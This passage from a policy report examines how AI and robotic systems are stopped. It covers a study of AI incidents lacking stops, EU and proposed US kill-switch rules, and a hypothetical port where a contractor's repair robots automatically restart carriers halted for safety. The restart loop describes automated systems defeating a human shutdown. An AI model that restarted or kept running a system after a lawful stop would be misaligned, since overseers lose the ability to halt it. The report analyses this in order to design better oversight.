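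The database also collects cases where something went wrong. It would seldom include a stop that prevented all harm, so the figure is a poor measure of how often people stop dangerous systems in time.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of cases. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80% of the time would both give that answer in 64% of cases. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

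Even so, the main result is fairly stable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop, and resolving the disputed cases differently raises the overall figure from 80% to 86%. The study is therefore good evidence that most AI harms in this database were not stopped.

The evidence about why stops were missing is weaker. Perez attributes 506 of the 632 missing stops to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. But the models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60% of cases, and a coding rule automatically classified deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal problem. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

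The pattern reverses for agentic systems, a category that includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was missing, the technology for it did not exist. These few cases are more relevant to repair robots than the hundreds of deepfakes. But the coding had no category for a system that somebody stopped and a repair loop then restarted, so the study can't show how often that happens.

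### What the law required in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that a person can safely halt the systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Neither duty applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed both. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

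Most robots will come under other rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the same amendment moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, has more specific requirements:

- An emergency stop must hold until somebody resets it, as under ISO 13850.
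- If machines are designed to work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.
- Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it, start it or move it to a safe position remotely. It must not be able to operate while this function is inactive.

These rules would help a single manufacturer's fleet, but they may not help when two companies' robots meet at a customer's site, because nobody may have designed them to work together. The regulation also lets machines in automatic mode restart by themselves after an ordinary stop if this creates no hazard. A repair robot that doesn't know why a machine stopped can't reliably judge whether restarting it would be hazardous.

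The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from producing output, cut off users and shut the technology down. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

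Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the record of the U.S. Congress, but it is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the next Congress begins in January. If it isn't passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

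Under the bill, the incidents that would allow the government to step in include "interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down. This clause doesn't mention intent, so it might cover a repair loop in which an ordinary program restarts a model after a lawful shutdown. But the bill doesn't require companies to prevent such a restart.

| Law | Must the system stay stopped? | Does it cover several owners' machines repairing one another? |
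|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | It must reach a safe halt, but nothing says for how long | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, after an emergency stop | Only machines designed to work together |
| The American bill | It sets no conditions for restarting | No |

### When three companies can each stop part of a system

Suppose a port company owns 40 driverless carriers that move containers. A contractor's four robots repair the carriers and restart any that have stopped, and the contractor earns money only while the carriers are running. A power company supplies the carriers' chargers through the same switch as the port's refrigerated containers, some of which hold medicines.

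One afternoon, a faulty map sends the carriers across a path where people are working.

| Who acts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Port company | All 40 carriers | The contractor's robots, which start them again |
| Contractor | The four repair robots | The carriers |
| Power company | The chargers and the refrigeration | The carriers and robots, until their batteries run down |

People are in danger, so the port company halts the carriers at once. If each repair robot needs five minutes to restart a carrier, all 40 are running again after 50 minutes. If the contractor takes 20 minutes to answer the phone and halt its robots, 16 carriers have restarted by then. The port company can limit the danger by repeating its stop command every minute, so that no restarted carrier runs for much more than a minute. Once the robots are off, one more command is enough to halt any carriers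 still running. The power company should leave the supply on, because cutting it would spoil the medicines and wouldn't stop the carriers soon.

Each company acted within its rights, and no company could have stopped the whole system alone. Perez recommends that every party whose help a stop would need agree to a binding plan before the machines start work. At the port, the plan could require the contractor's robots to obey the port company's stop command and give the chargers their own switch. It should also ensure that the contractor is still paid during an authorised stop, because otherwise the contractor loses money by leaving the carriers off.

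The plan should also specify who pays for a mistaken stop. A dispatcher who could be liable for a day's lost trade may wait for more evidence before halting the carriers, while people are still on the path.

### One authority or several?

The port's companies could instead give a single safety officer authority over all of them. Suppose each person responds in time on 95% of occasions. If all three companies have to act, they succeed about 86% of the time. Adding an officer who has to phone each of them lowers this to about 81%, because she might also fail to respond. She raises it, to 95%, only if she can operate all three stops herself.

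If any one of the three companies could operate a shared stop for the whole port, at least one would respond in time in 99.99% of cases. But if each stopped the port wrongly once every five years, the port would have three wrongful stops in that period instead of one. Machines with two stop channels involve the same trade-off. People, however, can also misuse a stop on purpose. For example, a company in a pay dispute might shut the port to put pressure on the others.

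A response can be faster when several authorities each have the power to order a stop. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, for example, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the American regulator on 13 March. Passengers in China didn't have to wait for the American decision. But each regulator could ground aircraft only within its own jurisdiction, so China's decision didn't stop the whole fleet.

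Independent organisations may also refuse to cooperate. Security companies and internet registries formed a voluntary coalition to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Perez quotes a participant's complaint that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

A central authority can compel people to act, but its mistakes affect everyone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The court made the government justify its decision but couldn't undo those losses.

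Either arrangement can make it unclear who is responsible. If anyone can press an unmonitored button, investigators may never learn who did. If three companies each control a part, each can say that its own part stopped correctly. The American bill addresses this for a single company by requiring the company to confirm that it has carried out an order and the government to verify it. At the port, somebody would have to get confirmation from all three companies and check that the carriers were still off an hour later.

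A reasonable compromise is to let any of the three companies halt the carriers and the repair robots, but make one named officer responsible for keeping them off. Whoever sends a stop command should sign it, as at the solar farm, and explain why to the officer soon afterwards, not beforehand. The power to cut the refrigeration should be separate and harder to use.

### Who may allow a restart?

The American regulator kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. It had set no end date, and it lifted the order only after specifying the changes every aircraft needed before flying again. An order to stop a fleet of robots could likewise make their return depend on fixing the danger rather than on a date.

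No single company at the port can vouch for everything. The port company can show that the map is correct, and the contractor can show that its robots have no old restart jobs waiting. The officer needs both confirmations before she releases the carriers. She doesn't need the power company's consent, because it didn't stop anything and can't judge the map. If the contractor withholds its confirmation to win a dispute about money, the port company needs somebody outside the dispute who can quickly overrule the contractor.

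Emergency orders also need a time limit, or a regulator could keep a business closed indefinitely without having to justify it. Perez proposes that orders to cut off AI systems' infrastructure expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. The orders should also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them.

If machines repair one another, an expiring shutdown order could cause an accident. Suppose a regulator's 48-hour order stopping the carriers lapses at three in the morning. If the contractor's robots treat that as permission to resume repairs, they will restart all 40 carriers before anybody has corrected the map. When an order ends, the port company should regain its right to restart the carriers, but they should stay off until a person decides to restart them.
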